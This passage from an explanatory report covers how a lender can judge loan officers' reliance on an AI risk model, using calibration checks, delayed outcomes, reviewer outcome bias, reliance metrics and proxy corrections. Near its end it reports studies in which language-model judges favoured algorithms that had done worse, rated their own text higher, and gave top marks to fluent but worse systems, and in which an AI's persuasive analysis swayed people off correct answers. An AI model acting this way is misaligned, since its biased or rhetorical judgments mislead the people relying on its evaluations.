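Checking calibration by probability band is more informative. The lender groups loans by the AI's stated risk and compares forecast and actual defaults in each group. Here the AI's forecasts implied about 26 defaults in the lower band, where 32 occurred, and 12 in the upper band, where 9 occurred. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and the interval for each band contains the AI's forecast. So far, the lender has no good evidence that the AI is miscalibrated.

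Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance can mislead when each case is judged separately. Judged this way, the 32 defaults among the 640 count as over-reliance. Among the 60 overrides, the 9 defaults count as under-reliance and the 51 repaid loans as successful corrections of the AI. The officers appear to have been right in 85% of their overrides, but they lost $3,000 on them because one default cancels the profit on nine good loans. Also, most of the 32 defaults counted as over-reliance would be expected in any sound group of loans. A lender should judge reliance by the profit or loss on groups of similar decisions and treat the case-by-case rates with suspicion.

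### Were the overrides a mistake?

The overrides lost an average of $50 each, but the 95% interval for their default rate runs from about 8%, at which the lender would gain $20 per loan, to about 26%, at which it would lose $160. If three of the nine defaulters had repaid, the group would have broken even. These loans were probably riskier than the other 640, but the lender does not yet know whether approving them was a bad policy.

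More cohorts would help. If officers kept making 60 such overrides a month and 15% kept defaulting, the lower end of the interval would pass 10% after about 140 overrides, so three monthly cohorts would be enough. Assessing an individual officer would take much longer, because one who makes six of these overrides a month would need almost two years to reach 140. The lender also risks blaming officers for bad luck. If it tested 40 officers whose overrides all broke even in the long run, it should expect about one to look like a proven loss-maker.

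The best evidence that checking recommendations against results is worthwhile comes from the courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. The paper develops a method to account for the missing outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

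*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. A court that tracked only this agreement rate could not tell whether the other 30% of decisions were insightful or careless without also checking their outcomes. The outcomes also suggest a better policy than banning overrides, which would have prevented the good ones too. Why some judges did better than others is less certain. *Man and machine* calls the evidence suggestive because it comes from only 62 judges.

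### Cohorts that are still maturing

A lender that waits nine months for one cohort will by then have made eight more months of loans. It can learn something from these too, if it knows how quickly defaults usually appear. Suppose 40% of the defaults in past cohorts appeared by month three, including borrowers whom the lender had judged unlikely to repay before they were 90 days late. A newer cohort of 700 loans has 14 defaults after three months. The projected total is

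14 / 0.40 = 35 defaults, or 5.0%.

The fair way to compare the two cohorts is at the same age. If the older cohort followed the usual pattern, it had about 16 defaults after three months, so the two look much the same. Without the projection, someone might compare the newer cohort's default rate so far, 2%, with the older cohort's final rate of 5.9% and conclude that the AI had become three times as good.

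The projection is also much less certain than a matured result. Chance could easily make the early count 8 or 23 instead of 14, and dividing by 0.40 magnifies the error, so the 95% interval for total defaults runs from about 19 to 59. The 40% might be out of date. If half of defaults now appear by month three, the projection falls to 28, and if only 30% do, it rises to 47. A new version of the AI could easily change the timing. For example, it might catch applicants who never intend to pay but miss those who will run out of money in the sixth month. Early defaults would then fall by a larger share than total defaults, and the projection would be too optimistic.

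A count of early defaults is itself a proxy for the total, and it depends on new loans maturing in the same way as old ones. This weakens the claim that true-up avoids the problems of proxies. Early defaults do have one advantage over missed payments, because each one is a real default that will still count in the final total.

### Why early outcomes are not a random sample

The projection has so far used one figure for every case, which fails when outcomes take longer to arrive for some kinds of case than for others. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) describes this problem at card networks such as Mastercard, where the delay before a fraud report arrives depends on the type of payment, the country and the bank that issued the card.

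Suppose a fraud team follows 20,000 payments that its AI approved, half from each of two issuers. One issuer reports 80% of its frauds within 30 days, and the other reports 20%. Each normally has 100 frauds, so the team receives 80 + 20 = 100 reports in 30 days and learns to double that count to estimate the total. Then criminals find a weakness at the slower issuer, and its frauds rise to 200. The team now receives 80 + 40 = 120 reports and projects 240 frauds, an increase of 20%, when the true total is 300, an increase of 50%.

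A larger sample would not fix this. Dhama shows that an analyst who scores only the cases with known outcomes will misjudge the fraud rate by

Cov(*f*, *q*) / E[*q*],

where *f* is a payment's probability of fraud, *q* is the probability that its outcome is available, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when riskier payments have slower outcomes. In the example the error is −0.3 percentage points, so the analyst would find a fraud rate of 1.2% instead of 1.5%. The number of payments does not appear in the formula. Criminals who know which issuers report slowly can also exploit the delay by concentrating their attacks there.

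The proposed correction weights each outcome by the inverse of its chance of having arrived. A report from the fast issuer counts as 1/0.80 = 1.25 frauds, and one from the slow issuer counts as 1/0.20 = 5. This gives the correct total, 80 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 300. The weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because five extra reports from the slow issuer now add 25 frauds.

Noise is worst for small issuers, whose reporting habits are hard to estimate. Dhama therefore moves their figures toward the network average, and adjusts them more when an issuer has less data. In one example, a regional bank with 500 payments a month appears to report only 15% of its frauds, so each report would count as 6.7 frauds. Giving the bank's own figure a third of the weight and the network average of 60% two-thirds produces 45%, so each report counts as 2.2 frauds instead. The same method also works for estimating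 how quickly banks report fraud.

Dhama also combines the weights with a model that predicts each payment's outcome. The estimate of the delay effect is then right if either the weights or the predictions are right. But the method requires that, among similar payments, fraud and legitimate cases become known equally fast. If banks settle obvious frauds first, the early reports will contain too few of the difficult cases, which may be the ones where people most need to know whether to trust the AI. It also fails for any group in which no outcomes arrive. The paper supports the method with proofs and invented examples but does not test it on real payments.

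In one of these examples, waiting would solve only part of the problem. Of 10,000 frauds, the network blocks 4,000, so nobody can confirm them. Issuers never report another 2,000, and they report 1,500 late. Of the 2,500 reports that arrive in time, about 200 have the wrong label, for instance because a bank recorded a fraud as an ordinary dispute. Waiting would recover the 1,500 late reports, but not the 6,000 frauds that are blocked or never reported, and it wouldn't correct the wrong labels.

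### Measuring trust calibration afterwards

Once the records include outcomes, the lender can ask how much its officers lost by trusting the wrong advice. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a single measure for this, the *trust calibration distance*:

*T* = *G* − *g*,

where *G* is the total reward from making the best possible decision every time and *g* is the reward that the person and the AI actually earned together. A distance of zero means that they followed each other's opinions only when this led to the best result.

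They tried the measure on data from an experiment in which 21 endoscopists judged videos of growths in the colon, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. Over 8,619 diagnoses, the distance was 3,390 for the doctors' first judgments, 2,640 for their final ones and 2,316 for the AI alone. Those distances correspond to accuracy rates of 80%, 85% and 87%. The doctors would have done slightly better even than their final judgments if they had always followed the advice.

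Henrique and Santos also want to tell people in advance when to trust an opinion. They use a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the details of a case, then adjusts its next choice based on the reward. Their version estimates the best answer from the facts of the case and the opinions of both the human and the AI, then marks any opinion that matches its estimate as one to trust. In tests on three existing datasets, they report rewards 10 to 38% higher. On the colon data, their best algorithm was right about 96% of the time.

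These results probably make the method look better than it is. The colon data used only 504 videos, each about 17 times, and the researchers shuffled the order, so the algorithm could often learn from earlier diagnoses of the same growth. A lender doesn't have this advantage, because it sees how an applicant's loan turned out only after deciding on it.

A second set of data, in which people estimated the risk that released defendants would break their terms, has a different problem, which is that its reward favors answering 0% over giving an accurate estimate. The reward was 100 minus the gap between the estimate and the result, which was either 0 or 100. The best algorithm earned exactly 744,700 points on 11,000 estimates in every one of 100 shuffles, which is what a rule would earn if it always answered 0% and 32% of the defendants broke their terms. At that rate, answering 0% earns 68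 points on average, while answering 32% earns only 56. The Brier score does not have this flaw, because 32% would score better than 0%. A lender that adopted the measure would need to choose its rewards carefully, or it might end up with an algorithm that rates every applicant as safe.

The distance between the officers' results and those of perfect foresight also counts bad luck as misplaced trust. If officers rightly approve 100 loans that each have a 5% risk of default, about five borrowers will still default. With perfect foresight, the officers would have refused those five, so the distance is about $4,500. The lender would learn more by comparing its officers' results with what it would have earned by always following the AI, but it would need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

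Delay is a further obstacle because Henrique and Santos assume that the reward for each decision is known at once and is accurate, leaving delayed rewards to later work. The distance itself can be calculated in December, but an algorithm that learns from each result cannot start learning until results arrive. Henrique (2026), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, later tested the idea with 500 participants, who made significantly better decisions when they could see the algorithm's indications. People may therefore be willing to use such a tool, but a lender would have to train it on loans that have already matured.

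### When the AI has already been replaced

The lender may not keep the same version of its AI for nine months. If it installs a new version in July, the results that arrive in December will be about a version it no longer uses. Critics of waiting can fairly ask what the lender gains from judging the old version accurately.

Because the lender kept the application data, it can test the new version before any officer sees its advice, by running it on the 700 old applications and comparing its forecasts with the known outcomes. If the developers trained the new version on the same loans, the test will make it look better than it is. The test also can't show how officers will respond to the new advice, which the lender can learn only by putting the new version into use.

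*SR-Fraud* (2026) used a similar replay to test a payment-fraud system, running it through past transactions in order. The system caught more fraud than conventional models, including ones that the researchers retrained periodically, while blocking the same number of payments. But because the transactions had already happened, payments that the system would have blocked still appeared in the later history of the same accounts, where they could affect its next decisions.

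The design of *SR-Fraud* suggests another way to preserve lessons from old outcomes. It stores them as rules separate from its language model, which keeps no memory between requests. A checking program adds and removes rules based on matured outcomes. A team could in principle keep the rules when it replaces the model, though it would have to check that they still help. The researchers acknowledge that they test many candidate rules without formally correcting for the number of tests, so some may have passed by luck.

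Some of what a lender has learned is still a useful starting point when the AI changes, such as how often missed payments lead to default or which officers override the AI well. The lender should still check both again, because a new AI may select different borrowers and make different mistakes.

How long to wait depends on how fast the world changes. Dhama treats this as a trade-off for teams that train fraud models. If a team leaves out the most recent Δ days of payments, the error that depends on its choice is

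*C* / *p*(Δ) + *ν*Δ,

where *p*(Δ) is the share of outcomes that arrive within Δ days, *C* reflects how much the team needs them, and *ν* is the speed at which fraud changes. The first term falls as outcomes arrive, while the second rises as the data get older. As an illustration, Dhama takes a typical card network and assumes that half of all fraud reports arrive within 23 days. On that assumption, a team that does not correct for missing outcomes should wait about 77 days.

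With the correction, Dhama recommends waiting two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. Not waiting at all can't be right, because no outcomes have arrived on day zero, so *p*(Δ) is zero and the first term is infinite. The mistake comes from an approximation that holds only when fraud changes slowly. Solving the equation exactly with the same figures gives a wait of about 31 days, or about 10 days if fraud changes ten times as fast. The correction still cuts the wait by more than half, but does not eliminate it.

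Instant payments are the hardest case, because customers have no chargeback process and few frauds ever get reported. Under Dhama's assumed figures, a team that made no correction would have to wait 358 days for complete results. Fraud patterns change from week to week, so by then both the AI and the frauds it was meant to catch would be different.

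## The case for judging decisions by what was known at the time

A reviewer can examine the reasons for a decision as soon as it is made, even if the result is months away. When the officer approved the $5,000 loan on March 2, the estimated default risk was 6%, well below the lender's break-even rate of 10%. If nothing in the file cast doubt on that estimate, approving the loan was a good decision, even though the borrower later defaulted. People who favor judging decisions this way argue that a reviewer could have said so in March, and that a reviewer who waited until December would probably have judged the officer less fairly.

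A same-day review can also catch errors before they cost the lender much. If the AI read a monthly income of $4,000 as $40,000, anyone who compares its inputs with the applicant's pay slips will notice, and the lender will know the recommendation was unsound without waiting to see whether the applicant defaults.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose officers approve 1,000 loans. In 900 cases they accept a risk of 6%. In the other 100 they overlook something in the file and accept a risk of 15%, which is high enough that the lender loses money.

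| | Approvals | Defaults | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions (6% risk) | 900 | 54 | 846 |
| Unsound decisions (15% risk) | 100 | 15 | 85 |

Of the 69 defaults, 54 came after sound decisions. A lender that investigated only defaults would spend most of its time questioning officers who had done nothing wrong, and it would never look at 85 of the 100 unsound approvals.

Luck averages out over many loans, but it takes a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two default rates, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the lender needs about

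*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

loans in each group. For default rates of 5% and 7%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200. The difference matters, since it is worth $20 per loan. But if each officer makes 70 loans a month, comparing two officers would take more than two and a half years of lending, plus nine months for the last loans to mature.

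Lapses in procedure are easier to detect than defaults because they can be much more common. If one officer skips the income check in 30% of files and another in 10%, the same formula gives a required sample of about 60 files per officer, which is less than a month's work. But the number of skipped checks is also a proxy, and it is only useful if skipping the check leads to worse loans, which someone has to test.

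### How knowing the result affects reviewers

Experiments suggest that reviewers mostly can't ignore a decision's result once they know it, so telling them can do harm. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the reviewer already knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers questioned eight students afterwards, and seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven had shown the bias too.

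In another of their experiments, 111 students read about a classmate who twice bet on drawing a red card. In one version, the classmate bet first on a deck of unknown composition and then on an ordinary deck. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch, so the classmate who lost both bets had chosen better than the one who won both. But after the wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate bet for them and one became less willing. After the losses, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

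Later studies with far more people found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who did not were biased too. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, used a harder test, in which the failed operation had a stated death rate of 2% and the successful one 8%. People still rated the riskier decision higher, at 1.66 compared with 0.88.

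Outcomes also influence how professional reviewers judge decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 real cases or copies that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

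These experiments do not show what reviewers would have said if they had not been told an outcome. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 191 Dutch doctors. The table gives the percentage who rated the care adequate.

| Case, and the quality of care it was written to show | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
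|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Doctors who did not know the outcome rated good care favorably 84% of the time and poor care 8% of the time. When they knew that the good care had ended badly and the poor care had ended well, those figures were 44% and 24%. In a fourth case, where the care was excellent, knowing the outcome made no detectable difference. Outcomes may therefore distort reviews most when a decision was flawed in some way, as many real decisions are.

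Asking reviewers to concentrate on the reasoning doesn't stop the outcome from influencing their judgment. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervising doctors graded trainees out of ten, with six as the lowest pass. The same reasoning received an average of 6.26 if the patient recovered and 5.25 if the patient came to harm. About 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the process rather than the outcome, and the scores did not change when the supervisors graded again after writing those comments.

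### Why the result looks obvious afterwards

*Hindsight bias*, a separate problem, makes an event seem more predictable than it was. In the classic demonstration, Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Some students first learned which ending had supposedly occurred. Those who learned that Britain had won gave that ending a probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those who learned no ending. Across all the events, learning an ending raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the increase was still 9.2 points.

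Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution. Similarly, a recent job change in a loan file may seem minor in March and an obvious warning in December.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) reports one of the failures, in which 431 Brazilians showed at most a small effect. The two failures may not be independent, because their titles and result summaries are almost the same. The Dutch study is more relevant to reviews of professional work. Doctors who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the original risk at 32%, while those who knew no outcome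 put it at 15%. If knowing about a default had a similar effect on a loan reviewer, a 6% risk would look like 13%, and an approval with an expected profit would look like one with an expected loss.

A written record of the 6% estimate should reduce hindsight bias, but it may not reduce outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey's students showed even though they were told the exact risk. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view may help. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff who review cases to consider what was known at the time. This is good advice, but the experiments suggest that people who already know the result will find it hard to follow.

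### Rules for blinded review

The safest rule is that reviewers should not know the result. A lender can easily follow it during the blind period, when nobody knows the result. The delay that causes so much trouble for other methods is an advantage here. For later reviews, the lender has to hide the outcome deliberately, and a few further rules make the hiding effective:

- Choose files at random, including refusals. If the lender sends only defaults for review, reviewers can guess how every loan ended.
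- Show the file exactly as it stood on the day, without later payments or notes.
- Ask reviewers for their own decision and risk estimate before they see the AI's advice or what the officer did.
- Ask specific questions about the process, such as whether the stated income matches the pay slips. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends this for reviews of physicians.
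- Give each file to at least two reviewers, who work separately.

### Measuring reliance against the best use of the same information

File reviews can show that an officer reasoned badly about the AI's advice, but not how much the lender lost as a result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that compares people's decisions with the best possible use of the information they had. It starts from the cases where a person's first judgment differs from the AI's advice. The *reliance level* is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI:

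*γ* = Pr(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ first judgment).

Four amounts then go into the calculation:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is what the lender would earn by always following the AI or always following the officers' first judgments, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two in each case, knowing the true risk for applicants with that information.
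- *R*ᵐ is what the ideal decision-maker would earn if it had to follow the AI as often as the officers did.
- *B* is what the officers' decisions earn.

The most that good judgment can add to the baseline is Δ = *R* − *R*₀. The officers' shortfall from the benchmark then has two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

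Suppose the AI recommends 100 applicants whom officers had first meant to decline. Sixty have steady jobs and a default risk of 4%, so lending to them earns $60 per applicant. The other 40 have just changed jobs and have a default risk of 16%, so lending to them loses $60 per applicant. The officers then approve 50 of the first group and 20 of the second.

| | Steady job, approved | New job, approved | Expected earnings |
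|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first judgment | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Always follow the AI (*R*₀) | 60 | 40 | $1,200 |
| Best use of the information (*R*) | 60 | 0 | $3,600 |
| Best use at the officers' reliance level (*R*ᵐ) | 60 | 10 | $3,000 |
| The officers (*B*) | 50 | 20 | $1,800 |

Here Δ is $2,400, the reliance loss is 600 / 2,400 = 25%, and the discrimination loss is 1,200 / 2,400 = 50%. The officers relied on the AI too much, following it in 70% of cases when 60% would have been best. But most of their loss came from following it on the wrong applicants. A general warning to trust the AI less would do little to reduce that loss, but pointing out the risk of a recent job change might help a lot.

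The measure also gives officers no credit for luck. About 17 of the 20 borrowers with new jobs will repay, and a case-by-case count would record those approvals as correct. This measure counts all 20 as mistakes because the officers could have seen the risk.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment with law school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgments would have added almost nothing. A third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, gives some support for recording a first judgment. Participants who predicted before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss, though a slightly higher discrimination loss.

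The drawback is that someone has to know the true risks, which come from past outcomes. All three experiments used cases with known answers. A lender could do the same by giving loan officers old applications whose loans have matured and scoring their decisions the same day.

The benchmark would still need to group similar applicants. If it treated every file as unique, it would assume perfect foresight, as the trust calibration distance does, and would earn about $9,100 in the example instead of $3,600. Guo and colleagues mainly used a benchmark like this, but they checked their conclusions with one that grouped similar cases. Their measure also covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it can't account for an officer who offers $3,000 instead of $5,000.

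### What reviewers cannot see

The main objection is that reviewers see only what someone wrote down. Suppose an applicant names two different employers on the phone, and the officer overrides the AI's advice and declines the loan but doesn't note why. A reviewer will probably mark the override as unjustified. The judges in the bail study who beat the algorithm seemed to use information it lacked, so a review of the written record might have ranked some of the best judges among the worst. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. Officers who know what reviewers look for can also write their files to match it.

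Reviewers who learned to lend under the rules that produced the AI's training data will tend to share its errors and so approve of them. The AI's explanation can also mislead them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading an AI's analysis raised participants' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but it also persuaded some people to give up correct answers. This is a good reason to have reviewers decide before they see the advice, even though some will then miss things the AI would have pointed out.

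Using an AI as the reviewer may make the problem worse. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that language models asked to bet on either a human expert or an algorithm, after seeing the past performance of both, tended to choose the algorithm even when it had done worse. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that models rated a text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that they had written it themselves. Hiding the source should remove that bias, but not a preference for confident prose. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge gave its highest rating to the system with the worst decisions, which recommended too many interventions but wrote fluently. That result comes from one type of judge and one task, and the researchers defined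 the right decisions themselves.

Defenders reply that blinding and multiple reviewers can remove much of the error. Using several reviewers is certainly wise, since nurses and physicians who read the same medical records agreed about the quality of care only a little more than chance would predict, according to *Health Care Quality*, a summary of research funded by a US government agency. Standard forms may help. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists who used a standardized review agreed more than chance would explain, though they may still not have agreed often.

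Extra reviewers correct only the errors that reviewers don't share. If each reviewer misses 20% of unsound decisions, independently of the others, a majority vote of three will miss about 10%. But if half of each reviewer's misses happen because the file lacks the crucial fact, the three will miss about 13%, and adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 10%.

The better reply is to test the reviewers' ratings against outcomes. Suppose they had rated 600 of the lender's 700 loans as sound and 100 as unsound before anyone knew the results. If 29 of the sound loans (4.8%) and 12 of the unsound ones (12%) then defaulted, the ratings would have helped predict defaults, since a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If both groups had defaulted at about 6%, the reviewers would only have been judging how tidy the paperwork was. Studies of AI advice in Kenya and Nigeria, discussed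 later, found that expert review and other measures can give different results, so a lender shouldn't assume that its reviewers would pass. The test takes nine months, but once the reviewers have passed it, the lender has better grounds for acting the same day on their ratings of new decisions.

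## The case for keeping a fast score and a slow score together

A lender that checks its reviewers' ratings against defaults learns how much weight to give their later ratings. It can check any early measure the same way, using a slow score based on defaults to correct a fast score based on proxies such as missed payments.

"Dual-track calibration" describes this practice but is not an established method. The evidence for it therefore comes from its parts, which statisticians, banks, drug regulators and forecasters developed separately, mostly for other purposes.

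Keeping both scores helps because proxies are quick but biased and outcomes are reliable but late, so each can make up for the other's weakness. A steady bias does little harm once it is measured, just as you can still tell the time from a clock you know is ten minutes slow. The lender needs old outcomes only to measure the bias, which may change more slowly than the default rate itself.

### The procedure

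1. **Log.** Keep the same record of each decision as for a true-up, and add every proxy on the day it becomes available.
2. **Score by proxy.** After 60 days, forecast the cohort's default rate from its missed payments, using a surrogate index.
3. **Wait** until the cohort matures.
4. **Score by outcome.** Count the defaults.
5. **Estimate the gap**, which is the actual default rate minus the forecast.
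6. **Correct.** Add the gap to the forecasts for cohorts that are still open.
7. **Adjust reliance.** Use the corrected forecast to decide how much of the AI's advice officers may accept without a second review.
8. **Demote** the proxy if the gap grows, so that it counts for less in later decisions.

Logging is easy to neglect. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to check its proxies. The researchers report that teams often had not logged the proxy in advance, or had stored it in a different system from the outcome and had to work out how to match the two.

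If the lender treated the 2% default rate of a three-month-old cohort as final, it would conclude that a forecast of 5.0% was 3 points too high and mistakenly lower a forecast of 6.0% for the next cohort to 3.0%. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error on 4.2 million mortgages. When they trained models on data that counted every loan without a default as good, the models' forecasts for the six most recent years of loans were too low by a median of 59–66%.

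Allowing for each cohort's age removed much of the error. In two further datasets, on small-business loans and federal civil cases, it cut the error by 73% and 91%. Yin and colleagues also tried to estimate whether each young cohort's outcomes were arriving faster or slower than usual, but this brought no significant gain. In one example, two years into a seven-year wait, estimating the speed as well would take 58 times as much data for the same precision. A lender that can't wait for a cohort to mature should therefore use the average timing of older cohorts and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

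### Correcting the forecast

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide the mathematics for the correction. Their method combines a small number of known outcomes with predictions for other cases. Let *f* be the forecast from proxies and *Y* the outcome, with *N* new loans and *n* matured ones. The corrected default rate is

*θ* = (1/*N*) Σ *f* (new loans) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y* − *f*) (matured loans).

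The left-hand sum gives the average forecast for the new loans, and the right-hand sum gives the gap. If the two groups of loans are independent, the variance is

Var(*θ*) = Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

The lender must have fixed its forecasting rule before it saw the matured outcomes. If it had fitted the 40% and 3% default rates to the matured cohort, the gap would be close to zero by construction.

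In the loan example, the matured cohort had a forecast of 5.01% and a default rate of 5.86%, so the gap is 0.85 percentage points. A newer cohort of 700 loans has 57 early missed payments, compared with 38 in the old one. Its forecast is

57 × 0.40 + 643 × 0.03 = 22.8 + 19.3 = 42.1 defaults, or 6.01%,

and adding the gap gives 6.86%. The standard errors below assume that 15 of the 41 defaulters in the matured cohort had missed an early payment.

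| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from missed payments | 6.0% | 0.4 points | 5.3% to 6.8% |
| Gap in the matured cohort | +0.85 points | 0.8 points | −0.8 to +2.5 points |
| Corrected forecast | 6.9% | 0.9 points | 5.1% to 8.7% |

One cohort is weak evidence that the forecasting rule is biased, because an unbiased rule would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about three times in ten by chance.

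The correction can also increase the error. If the true gap is *b*, the average squared error is 0.38² + *b*² without the correction and 0.38² + 0.83² with it, so a correction from one cohort helps only if the true gap is larger than about 0.8 points. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting an unbiased proxy always increases the average squared error.

Weak proxies are also a problem because, as *PPI++* (2023) points out, the original method can be less precise than using known outcomes alone when predictions are poor. Early missed payments account for only about an eighth of the variance in defaults. By assuming that the new cohort was like the old one, the lender could forecast 5.9% with a standard error of 0.9 points, which is about as precise as the corrected forecast. But that would ignore the 50% rise in missed payments, the kind of change a fast score is meant to detect.

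A partial correction is a reasonable compromise while the lender has few matured cohorts. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes multiplying the correction by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the lender would forecast 6.4%. This leaves half the bias in place but adds only half as much noise as the full correction. This value of λ is the best choice if the true gap is about as large as its standard error.

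### Does the old gap apply to new loans?

The correction assumes that the average gap, *Y* − *f*, is the same for new loans as for matured ones. Statisticians can usually guarantee this by choosing at random which cases to check, but the lender can check only matured loans, which are all older than the new ones.

In the recession example, where the two default rates rise to 50% and 5%, 8.7% of the new cohort would default. Correcting the forecast from 6.0% to 6.9% would remove only about a third of the error. Yin and colleagues' adjustment for age in mortgage forecasts also depends on old patterns continuing. It cut forecast errors by more than half after 2012 but by only 18–42% during the crisis of 2006–2012.

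The matured cases may also be the wrong kind of case. When a team at Meta wanted to know how common scams were on a messaging platform, it had expert judgments only for accounts from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were heavily over-represented. Experts judged 31.9% of these accounts to be scams. After Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. The prediction-powered correction, without reweighting, moved one proxy's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, which was still more than three times too high if the 3.0% is right. The team rejected all three proxies that it had considered. (Darmon and colleagues altered the figures in their case studies for confidentiality, but say that the relative sizes are right.)

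Even without a crisis, the gap is likely to vary from one cohort to the next. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) estimates this variation from past cohorts and adds it to the margin of error. The method needs only each cohort's forecast, result and standard errors.

Suppose the lender has 12 matured cohorts, whose gaps average 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 1.3. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.83, so the true gap varies with a standard deviation of

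*γ* = √(1.3² − 0.83²) = 1.0 point.

The new cohort's corrected forecast is then 6.8%, with a 95% interval of

6.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.38² + 1.0²), or 4.7% to 8.9%.

A lender that assumed a constant gap would have calculated an interval of 5.9% to 7.7%, less than half as wide. Making more loans each month would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from differences between months. In simulations by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, the ordinary prediction-powered intervals became less reliable as samples grew, because the chance error shrank while the bias remained.

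They also tested the adjustment on a set of experiments with long-term outcomes. It raised the share of intervals from proxies that overlapped with those from actual outcomes from 68% to 100%. But overlap is a weak test, and the adjusted intervals were on average 2.9 times as wide as the ones from actual outcomes. A fast score adjusted this way may therefore be too imprecise for some decisions.

The lender will also have to wait for enough past cohorts to estimate how much the gap varies. Darmon and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable with fewer than five cohorts and usually stable with ten or more. With monthly cohorts, it takes 13 months from the first decisions to have five matured cohorts and 18 months to have ten. If the lender replaces its AI every six months, it will never have ten cohorts from one version, so it has to assume that the gap carries over between versions too.

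Even a long record is out of date. In December, the lender has complete results for March's loans but only 60-day results for October's. If the gap has been growing by 0.25 points a month, a correction based on March will be 1.75 points too small for October.

### From scores to reliance

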